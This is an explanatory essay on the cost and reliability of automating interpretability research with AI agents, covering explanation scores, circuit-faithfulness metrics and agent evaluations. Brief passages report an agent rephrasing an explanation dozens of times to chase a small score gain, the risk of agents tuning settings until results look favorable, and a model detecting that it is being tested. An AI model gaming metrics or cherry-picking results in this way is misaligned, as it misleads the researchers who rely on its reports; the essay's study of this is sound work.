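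Even researchers with access to closed models often work on open ones. Several of AuditBench's creators work at Anthropic, but they used Llama and Qwen models, which they could release for others to study. *Activation Oracles*, however, includes experiments on a Claude Haiku model. Three co-authors ran all of these experiments, and at least two of the three, Subhash Kantamneni and Euan Ong, work at Anthropic.

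An AI agent outside the companies that build the strongest closed models can develop an interpretability method on an open model, but it can't check whether the method works on those closed models unless a company gives it access. An agent working on a mathematical proof doesn't need such access. Inside the companies, agents doing interpretability research could have full access, but so could agents doing capabilities research.

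To study how a mechanism develops, researchers need checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points in its training, not just the finished model's weights. Barez and colleagues note that checkpoints are still hard to obtain. A biologist who can raise a mouse from birth may have better access for studying development than a researcher who downloads a finished model.

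## Are interpretability experiments cheap and fast?

Claude Code's 78 experiments on Pando took about 20 minutes and cost about $8 each, on models with only about 2 billion parameters (the numbers set in training). Neel Nanda tells newcomers they can learn interpretability on their own because it has short feedback loops and needs only modest computing power. He suggests making a new plot every few minutes where the experiments allow it, and looking for a faster way to learn the same thing before running anything that takes more than half an hour.

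Nanda also warns beginners against projects that need a lot of computing power, so his claim is partly about experiments chosen because they need little of it. The cost of a study depends on how much researchers spend on running the model, storing its activations, training tools such as sparse autoencoders, using an AI to write explanations, and checking the results.

### Small models

Researchers usually measure the first and third of these in GPU-hours (one graphics processor used for one hour). *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025), a study of how chat training changes a model's features, breaks down the GPU time for models of 1 to 2 billion parameters. Collecting the activations took 8 hours per model on an H100, one of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs. Training a crosscoder, a kind of sparse autoencoder that can compare two models, took 10 hours on an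 older GPU, and finding the texts that most activated each feature took another 6 hours. Repeating every experiment in the paper would take about 180 GPU-hours, or about $540 at an assumed rental price of $3 per GPU-hour. An 8-billion-parameter model cost two and a half to three times as much. All these figures exclude experiments left out of the paper.

Storage can also be a problem, because a model produces thousands of numbers per token in every layer. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) recorded the activations of a 1-billion-parameter model on 300 million tokens. The recordings would have filled about 20 terabytes, but compression reduced that to around 4. The researchers used them to train a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. The transcoder imitates part of the model's computation and helps people trace circuits. Training took 17 hours on eight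 H100s, or 136 GPU-hours.

Training an interpretability tool usually takes much more compute than using it. The compute listed in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) adds up to roughly 900 to 1,000 GPU-hours. About three quarters of that went to training many versions of a transcoder, while one case study took only about 9 GPU-hours. Researchers can often skip this training by downloading a tool that someone else has published. For example, *Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides sparse autoencoders for every layer of seven models, the largest with about 30 billion parameters.

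The second premise is therefore true for small models. An AI agent can try an idea, see the result and try another within the hour. But programmers can often test their code in seconds, and small capabilities experiments can also be cheap.

### Very large models

An autoencoder costs more to train on a larger model because each token takes more computation, and because the model represents more concepts, which the autoencoder needs more tokens to learn. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* says that tens of millions of tokens can be enough for a small model, but that the company wanted 3 billion for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model with a trillion parameters.

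Goodfire recorded the activations of a single layer, which took up about 33 terabytes after compression. The job took six hours on 80 GPUs, or 480 GPU-hours. At the same assumed price, it would cost about $1,400, which many research groups could afford. But they would also need 80 suitable GPUs at once and software that Goodfire had to build.

The software was necessary because programs that run large models efficiently make activations hard to record. They merge text from different users into one batch, cut long documents into chunks and spread the model over several GPUs. Goodfire's engineers modified one of these programs to copy the activations without slowing the model, and to track which token each one came from. A simpler approach on the same hardware would have taken closer to a week, which would leave an agent without a short feedback loop.

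Covering every layer takes far more resources. For Gemma Scope 2, a set of tools for models of 270 million to 27 billion parameters, Google DeepMind (2025) stored about 110 petabytes of data, over 3,000 times as much as Goodfire. Tools that connect layers, such as cross-layer transcoders, are even harder to scale. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) explain in *Gemma Scope 2* that the number of parameters in such a tool grows with the square of the number of layers, so doubling the layers quadruples the parameters. They trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest models.

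Simpler methods, such as the subtraction that made Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehave, avoid most of this expense. McDougall and colleagues note that full sets of autoencoders remain costly compared with steering or probes, which are small classifiers trained to detect one concept in the activations. Pragmatic interpretability may therefore stay fairly cheap even on the largest models, as long as researchers can run those models.

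Many researchers lack the hardware to experiment on large models. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes a leap in difficulty above 70 billion parameters, since a model with 530 billion takes up about a terabyte of GPU memory before any experiment begins. The team built a shared service, the National Deep Inference Fabric, that keeps large open models running so researchers can send experiments to them. This removes much of the engineering, and an AI agent could use such a service as easily as a person could. But Europe had no equivalent as of August 2025, according to *eDIF* (2025), and the eDIF team was setting one up.

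### Do findings on small models carry over?

If small models work the same way as large ones, researchers can do most of their experiments on small models and check a few results on large ones. *Position* (2025), which argues that AI companies should have to release small versions of their best models, takes this view. It cites evidence that models' internal representations become more alike as the models grow, and that abilities improve smoothly with size. If this view is right, an intervention that works on the small version of a model should usually work on the large one.

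*Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of research on attention, is more doubtful, because each output of a larger model depends on more attention heads in more layers, which makes it harder to attribute a behaviour to any one head. *Position* holds that larger models gradually give each feature its own direction, which would reduce superposition, but the survey reports the hypothesis that superposition gets worse with size. If that hypothesis is right, autoencoders will be harder to train on the models people most want to understand.

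Direct tests have had mixed results. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) tested whether a larger model's circuits could be predicted from a smaller model's, without running the usual search on the larger model. Across six tasks and two model families, the predictions were partly successful, working best between Llama models of 1 and 3 billion parameters and less well when the size gap was larger or the models came from the Qwen-2.5 family. In some cases, the predicted circuit was more faithful than one found by a standard method on the larger model itself. Small models could therefore improve results as well as save money, but success between 1 and 3 billion parameters is weak evidence that the method would work at a trillion.

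A model's design may also matter more than its size. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) compared three kinds of circuit in six models and found that the design of the attention heads predicted a circuit's structure better than the number of parameters did. In models where groups of heads share some of their weights, a circuit was concentrated in one or two heads and broke cleanly when researchers ablated them. In models of similar size where each head has its own weights, circuits were spread out and changed with the input. A researcher who wants to use a small model as a stand-in for a large one should therefore check that the two have the same design, as well as how much they differ in size.

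Researchers can't use even a good substitute model to study behaviour that the substitute doesn't have. To learn how Claude Sonnet 4.5 detects that it is being tested, for example, they need a model that can detect tests.

### The price of an explanation

The cost of writing and checking an explanation depends mostly on which AI does the work and how much text it reads, so it needn't rise with the size of the model under study. In July 2024, researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, estimated that explaining 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost about $1,300 using Llama 3.1 or $8,500 using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 using earlier methods.

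Most of the saving came from cheaper checking. The earlier test had a language model predict a feature's activation on every token, which took about 24,000 input tokens for five passages. EleutherAI's tests mostly have the model answer simpler questions, such as which of five passages activate the feature at all, and need fewer than 800. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the old test would have cost $96,000 per million features and the new one $2,540.

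Since then, researchers have often spent more per feature to use better models and check explanations more thoroughly. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) used GPT-4.1 to explain 540 features for about $50. In *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026), GPT-5.2 wrote the explanations and GPT-5 mini checked them. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) built an agent that proposes an explanation, tests it on new passages and revises it up to four times.

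| Method | Year | Cost per feature (US cents) |
|---|---|---|
| Methods before EleutherAI's | estimated in 2024 | 13 |
| EleutherAI, Llama 3.1 | 2024 | 0.09 |
| EleutherAI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2024 | 0.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2025 | 9 |
| GPT-5.2, checked by GPT-5 mini | 2026 | 2.4 |
| Revising agent, GPT-4o mini | 2026 | 0.6 |
| Revising agent, GPT-5.4 (projected) | 2026 | 12 |

The last figure may be too low, because the same projection for GPT-4o mini gives about a third of the cost that Marin-Llobet and Ferrando measured. An unchecked label is still extremely cheap. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando put it at 0.02 cents and seven seconds with GPT-4o mini, so labelling all 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost about $300. Explaining and checking them at 2.4 cents each, the figure from *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate*, would cost about $35,000.

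### A survey of 70 million units

Low costs also make new kinds of study possible. Researchers had measured how understandable a unit in a vision model is by showing people images that activate it strongly and images that activate it weakly, then asking which of two new images would activate it more. In *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) replaced the participants with software that compares the new images with the examples, and scored more than 70 million units in 835 models. They estimate that paying people to do this would have cost about a billion dollars. An earlier study with human participants had covered 720 units in nine models.

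In the survey, models that classified images more accurately tended to have less understandable units, a pattern that a small sample could easily have missed. In one model that the researchers followed through training, the units became much more understandable during the first pass through the data and then steadily less so.

But the software was built to agree with the human test, which turned out to have a flaw. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, repeated the test for two of the models, replacing the strongly activating images with ones that carried almost no information about the unit. Participants should have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% on one model and 53.6% on the other, presumably because they could use the weakly activating images to rule out wrong answers. Correcting for this reversed which of the two models looked more understandable.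 Colin and colleagues didn't test the automated score, so the survey's main pattern may still hold, but a flaw in that score could affect all 70 million measurements.

### Checking takes over

As explanations get cheaper, checking them makes up more of the cost. In the project that explained 540 features for $50, writing the explanations cost $5 and scoring them cost $45. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the AI that wrote an explanation saw at most 30 examples of the feature's activity, while the AI that tested it could see up to 150, including passages chosen to be confusing. Evaluation can also take more computing power than training. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) used about 84 GPU-hours to train autoencoders on language models and 500 to 650 to evaluate them at different stages of training.

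More automatic testing doesn't always produce better explanations. One of Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's features was first labeled as being about knowledge and technology, and their agent found that it responded to informal French. One of the agent's revisions scored higher than the first label for 79% of features with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet and 64% with GPT-4o mini. But the agent made up to four revisions per feature, and if all five labels were equally good, a revision would score highest 80% of the time by chance.

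People could check the explanations instead, but human labor doesn't get cheaper when experiments do. Checking EleutherAI's 1.5 million explanations at one minute each would take 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work.

Nanda's account of how researchers learn suggests a similar limit. They find out within minutes or hours whether their code works and what a single experiment shows, but they need weeks to find out whether they chose the right experiment and months to learn to come up with good research ideas. Quick experiments shorten the first kind of feedback far more than the other two.

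## Can explanations be scored by simulating what they predict?

If an explanation of a unit is right, someone who knows only the explanation should be able to predict when the unit will be active. In 2023, OpenAI researchers turned this idea into a score when they used GPT-4 to explain GPT-2's neurons. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) describes the method in terms of three models. The *subject* is the model under study. The *explainer* reads passages on which one neuron is highly active, along with the neuron's activation on each token, and writes a short explanation. The *simulator* receives the explanation and test passages without activations, and predicts the neuron's activation on each token. The *simulation score* is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

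Write aᵢ for the real activation on token i, pᵢ for the predicted one, and ā and p̄ for their averages. The correlation is

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(pᵢ − p̄) / √[Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(pᵢ − p̄)²]

The score equals 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the activations, and it is close to 0 if the two are unrelated. Only the pattern matters, so doubling every prediction leaves the score unchanged.

### A worked example

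Suppose the explanation is "the colour blue" and the test passage is "She wore blue and navy".

| | She | wore | blue | and | navy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 8 | 1 | 6 |
| Predicted activation | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 |

Both rows average 3. Subtracting it gives −3, −3, 5, −2, 3 for the real activations and −3, −3, 7, −3, 2 for the predictions. The products of these pairs add up to 65, and the squares add up to 56 and 80. The score is therefore 65 / √(56 × 80), or about 0.97.

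Now suppose the neuron also responds to contract law. The passage contains no legal language, so the score is still 0.97, although the explanation misses half of what the neuron does. If we add a second passage, "The contract is void today", the real activations might be 0, 7, 0, 8, 0, while the simulator predicts zero throughout. The correlation over all ten tokens then drops to 0.58, even though the explanation hasn't changed, because the test now includes text for which the explanation gives wrong predictions.

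### Which texts go into the test?

Most neurons are rarely active, so a small random sample of text may contain nothing for the simulator to predict. OpenAI therefore also reported scores on a mixture of random passages and the passages that activated the neuron most strongly. The mixture makes explanations look better. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports significantly lower scores on random passages alone, though autoencoder features still scored higher than the alternatives it tested.

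Random passages are also poor at catching explanations that are too broad. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, imagine a neuron that responds only to "2000", with the explanation "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of what the explanation predicts is false, but the test reveals this only if one of the five random passages contains "2001". If a fraction q of all passages contain it, the chance of that is

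1 − (1 − q)⁵ ≈ 5q

If one passage in a thousand mentions 2001, the test will miss the error 99.5% of the time.

The researchers then checked 300 real explanations, all with simulation scores of at least 0.8. For each, they had GPT-3.5 write sentences that should activate the neuron, and they searched a large body of text for words that did activate it. The neurons were active in only 64% of the cases where the explanations predicted activity, and the explanations covered only 50% of the cases where the neurons were active. One neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on a sentence about Wednesday but not on one about Thursday, and was also active on a sentence about Philadelphia.

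These explanations still averaged 0.56 on a measure that combines the two percentages, while explanations paired with random neurons got zero. Within the group, explanations with higher simulation scores weren't more accurate. But all 300 had high scores, so this is weak evidence about whether the score can separate good explanations from terrible ones. It probably can, since OpenAI found that people preferred explanations with higher scores. But an agent whose explanation already scores 0.8 can't rely on the score to decide what to fix.

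### Asking a judge for yes or no

A feature from a sparse autoencoder is inactive on most tokens, so knowing whether it is active matters more than knowing exactly how active it is. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) therefore treats an explanation as a rule for sorting texts into those that activate the feature and those that don't. EleutherAI's tests that use less compute are based on this approach.

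In *detection*, a judge model reads the explanation and several passages, and picks out those that should activate the feature. If the explanation is "the tight end position in American football", the judge should choose "Patriots tight end Rob Gronkowski" and reject a passage about the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings*. In *fuzzing*, some words in each passage are marked, and the judge decides whether those words activate the feature. An explanation that only identifies the right topic might pass detection but should fail fuzzing. A third variant, *embedding*, replaces the judge with a small model that converts the explanation and the passages into lists of numbers. The explanation's numbers should be closer to those of passages that activate the feature than to those of other passages.

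The average of detection and fuzzing had a correlation of 0.61 with the simulation score, so these two tests measure something similar to simulation and have a similar weakness. EleutherAI's example is a feature that activates on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word 'stop'" is too broad, but few random passages contain the word, so the judge rarely sees one where the explanation fails. When EleutherAI had a model write new passages from explanations, a significant fraction of the explanations didn't produce passages that activated the feature.

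### Functions with known answers

To measure how often an AI explains something correctly, researchers need cases where they already know the right answer. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) provides a benchmark of more than 2,000 such cases. Each is an invented function that an agent can run on any input but can't look inside. Some functions do arithmetic, and some rearrange letters. Some imitate neurons by returning a high number for words related to a concept such as road transport. Others recall facts, sometimes with an exception, such as a function that gives the capital of any country outside South America.

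The best agent, built on GPT-4, failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. It often found the general pattern but missed exceptions, partly because it started with common words such as "apple", "dog" and "car", which reveal little about a function that responds only to spiders. Giving it a few relevant examples to start from raised its score on the concept functions from 56% to 89%.

Much stronger models have appeared since, so the failure rate is mostly of historical interest, but the difference in scores between tests is still relevant. For the functions that rearrange letters, the researchers ran the agent's code on ten inputs and required an exact match on all of them. The agent succeeded on 23% of the functions. They also gave the agent's description in words to a judge, which had to pick the function's real output from three candidates. The agent scored 82% on this test, where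 guessing would give about 33%. The second test was much easier because two of the candidates came from other functions, so a vague description was often enough.

FIND can reveal when a test is too lenient because the right answers are known. Nobody knows the right answer for a real neuron, so a lenient judge can keep accepting a vague explanation indefinitely.

### When human experts score worst

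In a 2026 study, Parkhamchuk and Payne compared automatic explanations with human ones. They began by checking how Delphi, EleutherAI's standard software for explaining features, explained the first 50 features in one layer of Gemma-2-2B. They judged that 19 of the 50 explanations (38%) had failed. Seven were too broad or too narrow, and two were simply wrong, such as "short substrings" for a feature that responds to tokens ending in "u". Three were unclear or far too long. The other seven described the text that came before, when the feature was about what the model would write next.

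They then built an agent to fix these problems. It could write passages to test a hypothesis, look for counterexamples, steer the model and revise its explanation. They also had interpretability researchers explain the features with similar tools. The table gives the average scores, in per cent, for the 27 features that all three explained.

| Source of explanation | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average |
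|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 85.1 | 78.8 | 87.5 | 83.8 |
| Agent with experimental tools | 80.9 | 76.5 | 87.5 | 81.6 |
| Human experts | 58.0 | 58.9 | 85.9 | 67.6 |

The agent's experiments didn't raise its score above Delphi's, and the experts scored lowest by a wide margin. Either the experts wrote poor explanations or the tests gave good ones low scores.

The results for one feature give good reason to doubt the tests. Delphi's explanation, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5% on detection. The expert's explanation, which also included "thus far" and "to date", scored 59%. A careful judge would have accepted every "so far" passage under either explanation. The additions should have lowered the score only on inactive passages containing "thus far" or "to date", and a random sample would have very few of those. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from the judge, Claude Haiku 4.5,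 which had trouble applying the more complicated description.

For another feature, the expert wrote that it anticipates a next word related to applications. Parkhamchuk and Payne consider this explanation the correct one, but it scored 55%, while Delphi's description of the preceding text scored 85.5%. The test measures how well an explanation identifies the passages that activate a feature, so an explanation of what the feature anticipates gets little credit. Parkhamchuk and Payne estimate that about 15% of the features anticipate the next word in this way.

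Parkhamchuk and Payne set the criteria for a good explanation, and the experts wrote theirs to meet those criteria, so the claim that the human explanations were better has no independent support. The sample is also small. An explanation with so many qualifications that a language model can't apply it may not be much use to a person either. And human explanations don't always score lower, since OpenAI found in 2023 that they were better than GPT-4's.

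Low scores may also be due to the features themselves. The best of the three explanations averaged 91.6% for features that respond mostly to a single token, but only 76.7% for features whose activity was spread over many different tokens. Parkhamchuk and Payne take this as weak evidence that many autoencoder features have no clean description, which would limit the score of any explainer, human or not.

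On balance, the study is better evidence that the score is weak than that the experts are. This matters for automation because an agent will aim for whatever score it is given. In one run, the agent rephrased an explanation 45 times in pursuit of a 2% improvement, without investigating further. The agent seldom used the steering tool because steering didn't improve its scores, even though it could have revealed the features that concern the next word. A simple script that tried several styles of explanation and kept whichever scored highest beat both Delphi and the agent.

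### High scores from random networks

A different kind of check applies the whole procedure to a network that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this with Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers, trained sparse autoencoders on the resulting activations, and had a language model explain and score 100 features from each autoencoder.

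In the largest model, the fuzzing scores for the random networks overlapped with those for the trained one. As a control, the researchers fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each word, and the scores fell almost to chance. The procedure can therefore produce seemingly meaningful explanations for networks that compute nothing useful, though it doesn't do so for everything.

The explanations for the random networks may have been accurate. A random network still turns each word into a consistent pattern of numbers, so an autoencoder can find a feature that is active only on "Tuesday", and "the word 'Tuesday'" is an accurate explanation of that feature. Heap and colleagues found that features from random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens, while those from the later layers of trained networks were more abstract. The score measures how well an explanation fits a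 feature, so it can't show whether the model learned anything interesting.

Heap and colleagues don't conclude that autoencoders fail on trained models, and they found a wider gap between trained and random networks in the smaller models. Other measures can distinguish trained networks from random ones. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) compared how features relate to one another in a random Pythia model and in the trained one, and found very little similarity.

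### Scores that don't depend on the explanation

A rule can even score well without reading the explanation. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined fuzzing tests for 500 GPT-2 features on Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts features and their explanations. The site's software had trimmed most of the activating passages so that the most active token was exactly in the middle. A rule that answered "yes" whenever the middle token was marked got 97.9% right, compared with 83.8% for the language models that read the explanations. Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the software. If the marks on the inactive passages were instead placed at random, the rule would score 88.0%.

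The judges may not have used this shortcut, since they rarely followed the middle token in the few cases where it pointed to the wrong answer. Chen also built a cleaner test, with passages cut at random points, and ran it with a commercial model designed to choose among fixed answers. The model's simulation score was 0.331 with the real explanations and 0.013 with shuffled ones, so the score must have depended on the explanations. The old and new tests ranked the features similarly.

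An AI trained on such data is more likely to learn the shortcut. Chen trained a small model to predict activations on the Neuronpedia passages, and it scored 0.526 on features it hadn't seen. The same kind of model trained without explanations scored 0.438, or 83% of that. An explainer or simulator trained to maximise its score could therefore make most of its apparent progress without getting better at interpretability.

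Scores can also change with incidental details of the procedure, such as which texts are sampled. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) scored the same features repeatedly while changing one part of the procedure at a time. With a different random set of texts, the ten features with the highest simulation or detection scores were no more likely than chance to stay in the top ten. The average over all features hardly changed, which makes the problem easy to overlook. Fuzzing scores were unstable even when only the wording of the explanation changed. Detection was the most reliable test overall, but its results were also inconsistent when the texts changed.

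An agent that compares two explanations on one small sample may therefore keep the one that scored higher by chance. Larger samples should reduce this risk, and an agent can collect them easily. They won't help with an explanation that is accurate but fits many features. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026), McCann looked at 722 features that experts had labelled by hand and found the label "plural nouns" on 101 of them. Some of these were active mainly in algebra and others in scientific writing, yet each could get a high detection score with that same label.

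### Harder tests

Most of these problems have a plausible remedy. To catch explanations that are too broad, researchers can replace the random passages with ones that look similar but don't activate the feature. For the feature that responds to "don't stop", these would include "the bus stop" and "please stop". EleutherAI proposed finding such passages by looking at what activates similar features. McCann suggests a stricter version, in which the judge must use the explanation to tell a feature's passages from those of its closest neighbours. The explanation "plural nouns" would then score about 50%, the same as guessing, against another plural-noun feature. McCann estimates that this version would take about 32 times as many calls to the judge, and hasn't yet tried it with a judge.

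*SAEExplainer* (2026) used a similar test with people, who read an explanation and two passages on related subjects, then chose which passage activated the feature. They chose correctly more often with explanations from its specially trained explainer than with those from other methods. But random passages are still common. *DECODE* (2026), a system for diagnosing bad explanations, relies on scores that compare activating passages with randomly chosen inactive ones, though it uses three explanations per feature and three scores for each explanation.

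Combining several scores makes an explanation less likely to do well only because of the quirks of one test. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando did this in May 2026 with the agent that revises its own explanations. For each hypothesis, the agent writes 12 passages that should activate the feature and 12 closely matched ones that shouldn't, and runs them all through the model. It then ranks the explanations on seven measures and tries to fix the weakest points of the best ones. If two quite different explanations do equally well, it reports both.

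The seven measures overlap a good deal. Four are a language model's judgements, and two are different statistics calculated from the same activations. The agent also uses the measures to guide its revisions, so a high final ranking may partly reflect that it was revising to score well on them.

One of the four revisions would win 80% of the time by chance, and none of the three models clearly beat that rate. With Claude 4 Sonnet, on 60 features, the original won 17% of the time and the revisions won 17%, 22%, 22% and 23%, close to an even split. With GPT-4o mini, on 1,600 features, the original won 37% of the time, nearly twice the 20% expected by chance, so the typical revision was probably worse than the original.

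Some revisions were clearly improvements, such as the one about informal French. To find out how often revision improves an explanation, researchers could compare only the agent's final explanation with the original, using new passages chosen by someone else. The experiment would take few resources, and an AI could run most of it.

An explanation can predict a unit's activity perfectly and still leave part of its role unexplained. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. The neuron might cause the model to capitalize the next word, or it might help the model count sentences. Both explanations predict the same activations, so they get the same simulation score on any text. Researchers have to change the neuron's activation to see which is right.

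## Can explanations be tested by intervening on the model?

Suppose a researcher sets OpenAI's full-stop neuron to zero. If the neuron makes the model capitalise the next word, the model should use fewer capitals. If it helps the model count sentences, the capitals should stay, but the model should make more mistakes when asked for exactly five sentences. This test can distinguish the two explanations even though their simulation scores are the same.

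An explanation can pass a predictive test even if it describes something the model represents but never uses. In the Pando experiments, autoencoder features showed the colour of every car, even in models whose decisions ignored colour. A causal test is stronger because intervening on colour should change decisions only in models that rely on it.

### Three kinds of intervention

Ablation tests whether the model needs a component by removing it. If a behaviour gets worse, the component contributed something to it, though the test doesn't show what. If the behaviour doesn't change, the component may still matter, because other parts of the network can compensate for its loss.

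*Activation patching*, in which the researcher copies a component's activation from one run of the model into another, gives more detail. For example, she might run the model on "The capital city of Italy is" and insert an activation from the same sentence about Austria. If "Vienna" becomes more likely, the component carries information about which country the sentence mentions. If nothing changes, the component may have no effect on the answer, or it may carry something the two sentences share, and she would need to try other pairs to find out which.

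Steering shows that a direction in the activations can control a behaviour. It is weaker evidence that the model uses this direction without steering, since strong steering can produce activations that ordinary text never would. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) describes a dispute over a similar problem, in which an intervention may activate a normally dormant pathway and so give a false picture of the mechanism.

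### A score for circuits

Researchers often test a circuit by ablating everything outside it and measuring how much of the behaviour remains. A standard example is the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". This task is called indirect object identification. The score is the model's preference for "Mary" over "John", measured as the difference between the raw numbers it gives the two names before turning them into probabilities. The usual faithfulness ratio is

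(circuit score − score with everything ablated) / (full-model score − score with everything ablated)

If the circuit scores 3.1, the full model 3.5 and the fully ablated model 0.3, the ratio is

(3.1 − 0.3) / (3.5 − 0.3) = 2.8 / 3.2 = 0.875

The circuit therefore recovers 87.5% of the preference that ablation destroys. The ratio can also exceed 1. GPT-2 has attention heads that lower its preference for the correct name, and if leaving them out raised the circuit's score to 3.9, the ratio would be 1.125. Barez and colleagues warn that such ratios can take extreme values when the two scores in the denominator are close. They add that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once.

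The ratio measures whether researchers have found the right components, and it would be the same even if they had completely misunderstood what each one does. An agent can try to raise the ratio when it searches for circuits, but it needs other tests to check its explanations of them.

### The choice of ablation

Ablating a component can mean setting its activation to zero, to its average over many texts, or to its value on another text. Suppose using averages left the fully ablated model with a score of 1.9 instead of 0.3, while the circuit still scored 3.1. The ratio would fall from 0.875 to 0.75, even though the circuit and the model were the same.

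The choice can also affect whether a group of neurons seems to matter at all. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) selected 12 neurons in a small Qwen model that was answering two-option questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. Zeroing the selected neurons also cut the preference by 24% on ten new questions. But when Yavuz replaced their activations with those from other capital questions, the preference barely changed. Their activations were nearly the same for every question, so they probably supplied a constant signal that the model needed. There was no sign that they carried information about any particular city. An agent that tried only zero ablation could easily have reported that it had found the model's knowledge of capitals.

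In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) measured how much such choices matter when researchers search for a circuit. The study covered one task, indirect object identification in the smallest GPT-2, and ran 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published software. The settings included the search method, the type of ablation, the score and several others. About half the combinations produced no circuit that met the required threshold. For each of the other 7,561, a fixed program wrote a short statement of the circuit's size and the layers it relied on most.

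The most common statement, from 41% of these combinations, attributed the behaviour to a large circuit mainly in the early layers. The second most common, from 28%, attributed it to a small circuit mainly in the late layers. Two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73% of the time. Fixing the type of ablation reduced this only to 70%, and fixing the score reduced it to 59%.

Much of this disagreement came from differences in circuit size. Among circuits of the same size, the statements differed 27% of the time, compared with 42% for randomly drawn circuits. The search was therefore finding something real, but a single run would be weak evidence about where the model performs the task. AI may be well placed to reduce this problem. A human team would seldom repeat an analysis thousands of times, whereas an agent could run it with all the reasonable settings and report only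 the conclusions that most of them support. But the agent could also keep changing the settings until it got a favorable result.

### An agent that seemed to match the experts

Researchers have already given agents these tools. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built such an agent with Claude Opus 4.1 and asked it to explain what each component did in circuits whose components were already known.

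For each component, the agent received 20 example prompts and some initial measurements. It could look at which words an attention head attended to, use the logit lens, and run activation patching on sentences it wrote. In each round it analysed the latest results, proposed several hypotheses and chose experiments to distinguish between them. It averaged 4.5 rounds and 14 tool calls per component. Claude then sorted the components into groups with similar jobs, without running any more experiments.

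Human researchers had already published explanations of all six circuits:

| Task | Model | Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Name who receives an object | GPT-2 Small | 18 attention heads |
| Name who receives an object | Pythia-160M | 14 attention heads |
| Complete a year later than a given one | GPT-2 Small | 8 attention heads, 4 MLP layers |
| Give the last letter of an acronym | GPT-2 Small | 8 attention heads |
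| Name an object's colour | GPT-2 Medium | 27 attention heads |
| Say what a box contains | Llama-7B | 64 attention heads |

An MLP layer is a layer of neurons that processes each position in the text separately. GPT-5 judged which published descriptions the agent's explanations matched. Agreement was fairly high, though rarely perfect, and at first the agent looked competitive with the experts.

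A much simpler system did about as well. In it, Claude received a fixed set of measurements, including patching results for randomly chosen sentences, and wrote an explanation straight away. The agent's ability to design its own experiments brought no consistent benefit, at least on this measure.

One reason to distrust the agreement is that Claude's training data probably included the published answers. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the GPT-2 circuit for indirect object identification, it listed specific heads and their published roles without running anything. GPT-5, the judge, could also recall the circuit. Claude's explanations showed little sign of memorization, since they mostly used different terms from the original paper and contained mistakes. On the box task, Claude didn't report knowing the published result but could guess a similar mechanism from the task alone.

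The researchers mixed scrambled results into the real ones to test whether the agent was using its experiments at all. Its accuracy dropped sharply once more than 70% of the mixture was scrambled, so it can't have been relying on memory alone. Below that level, accuracy hardly dropped, either because Claude could work out the answer despite the noise or because it already knew it.

The published explanations weren't fully reliable either. Experts had described one head in Pythia as attending to the previous token, but across 150 ordinary passages, that token received the most attention only 42% of the time. An agent that noticed this would lose marks because its correct answer differed from the published one.

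Haklay and colleagues then tried a causal test that needs no expert answers. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should make little difference to the model's output. They used this to score how well each grouping put similar heads together, on a scale from −1 to 1. In the five circuits they tested this way, the expert groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21, and random ones between −0.28 and −0.18. The agent's average ranged from −0.13 to 0.07 and was below the experts' score in every circuit. So the agent had found some structure, but less than the experts had. The comparison with published answers had partly hidden this difference. However, the swap test measures only the quality of the groups, not the accuracy of the descriptions of what they do.

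### Circuits with known answers

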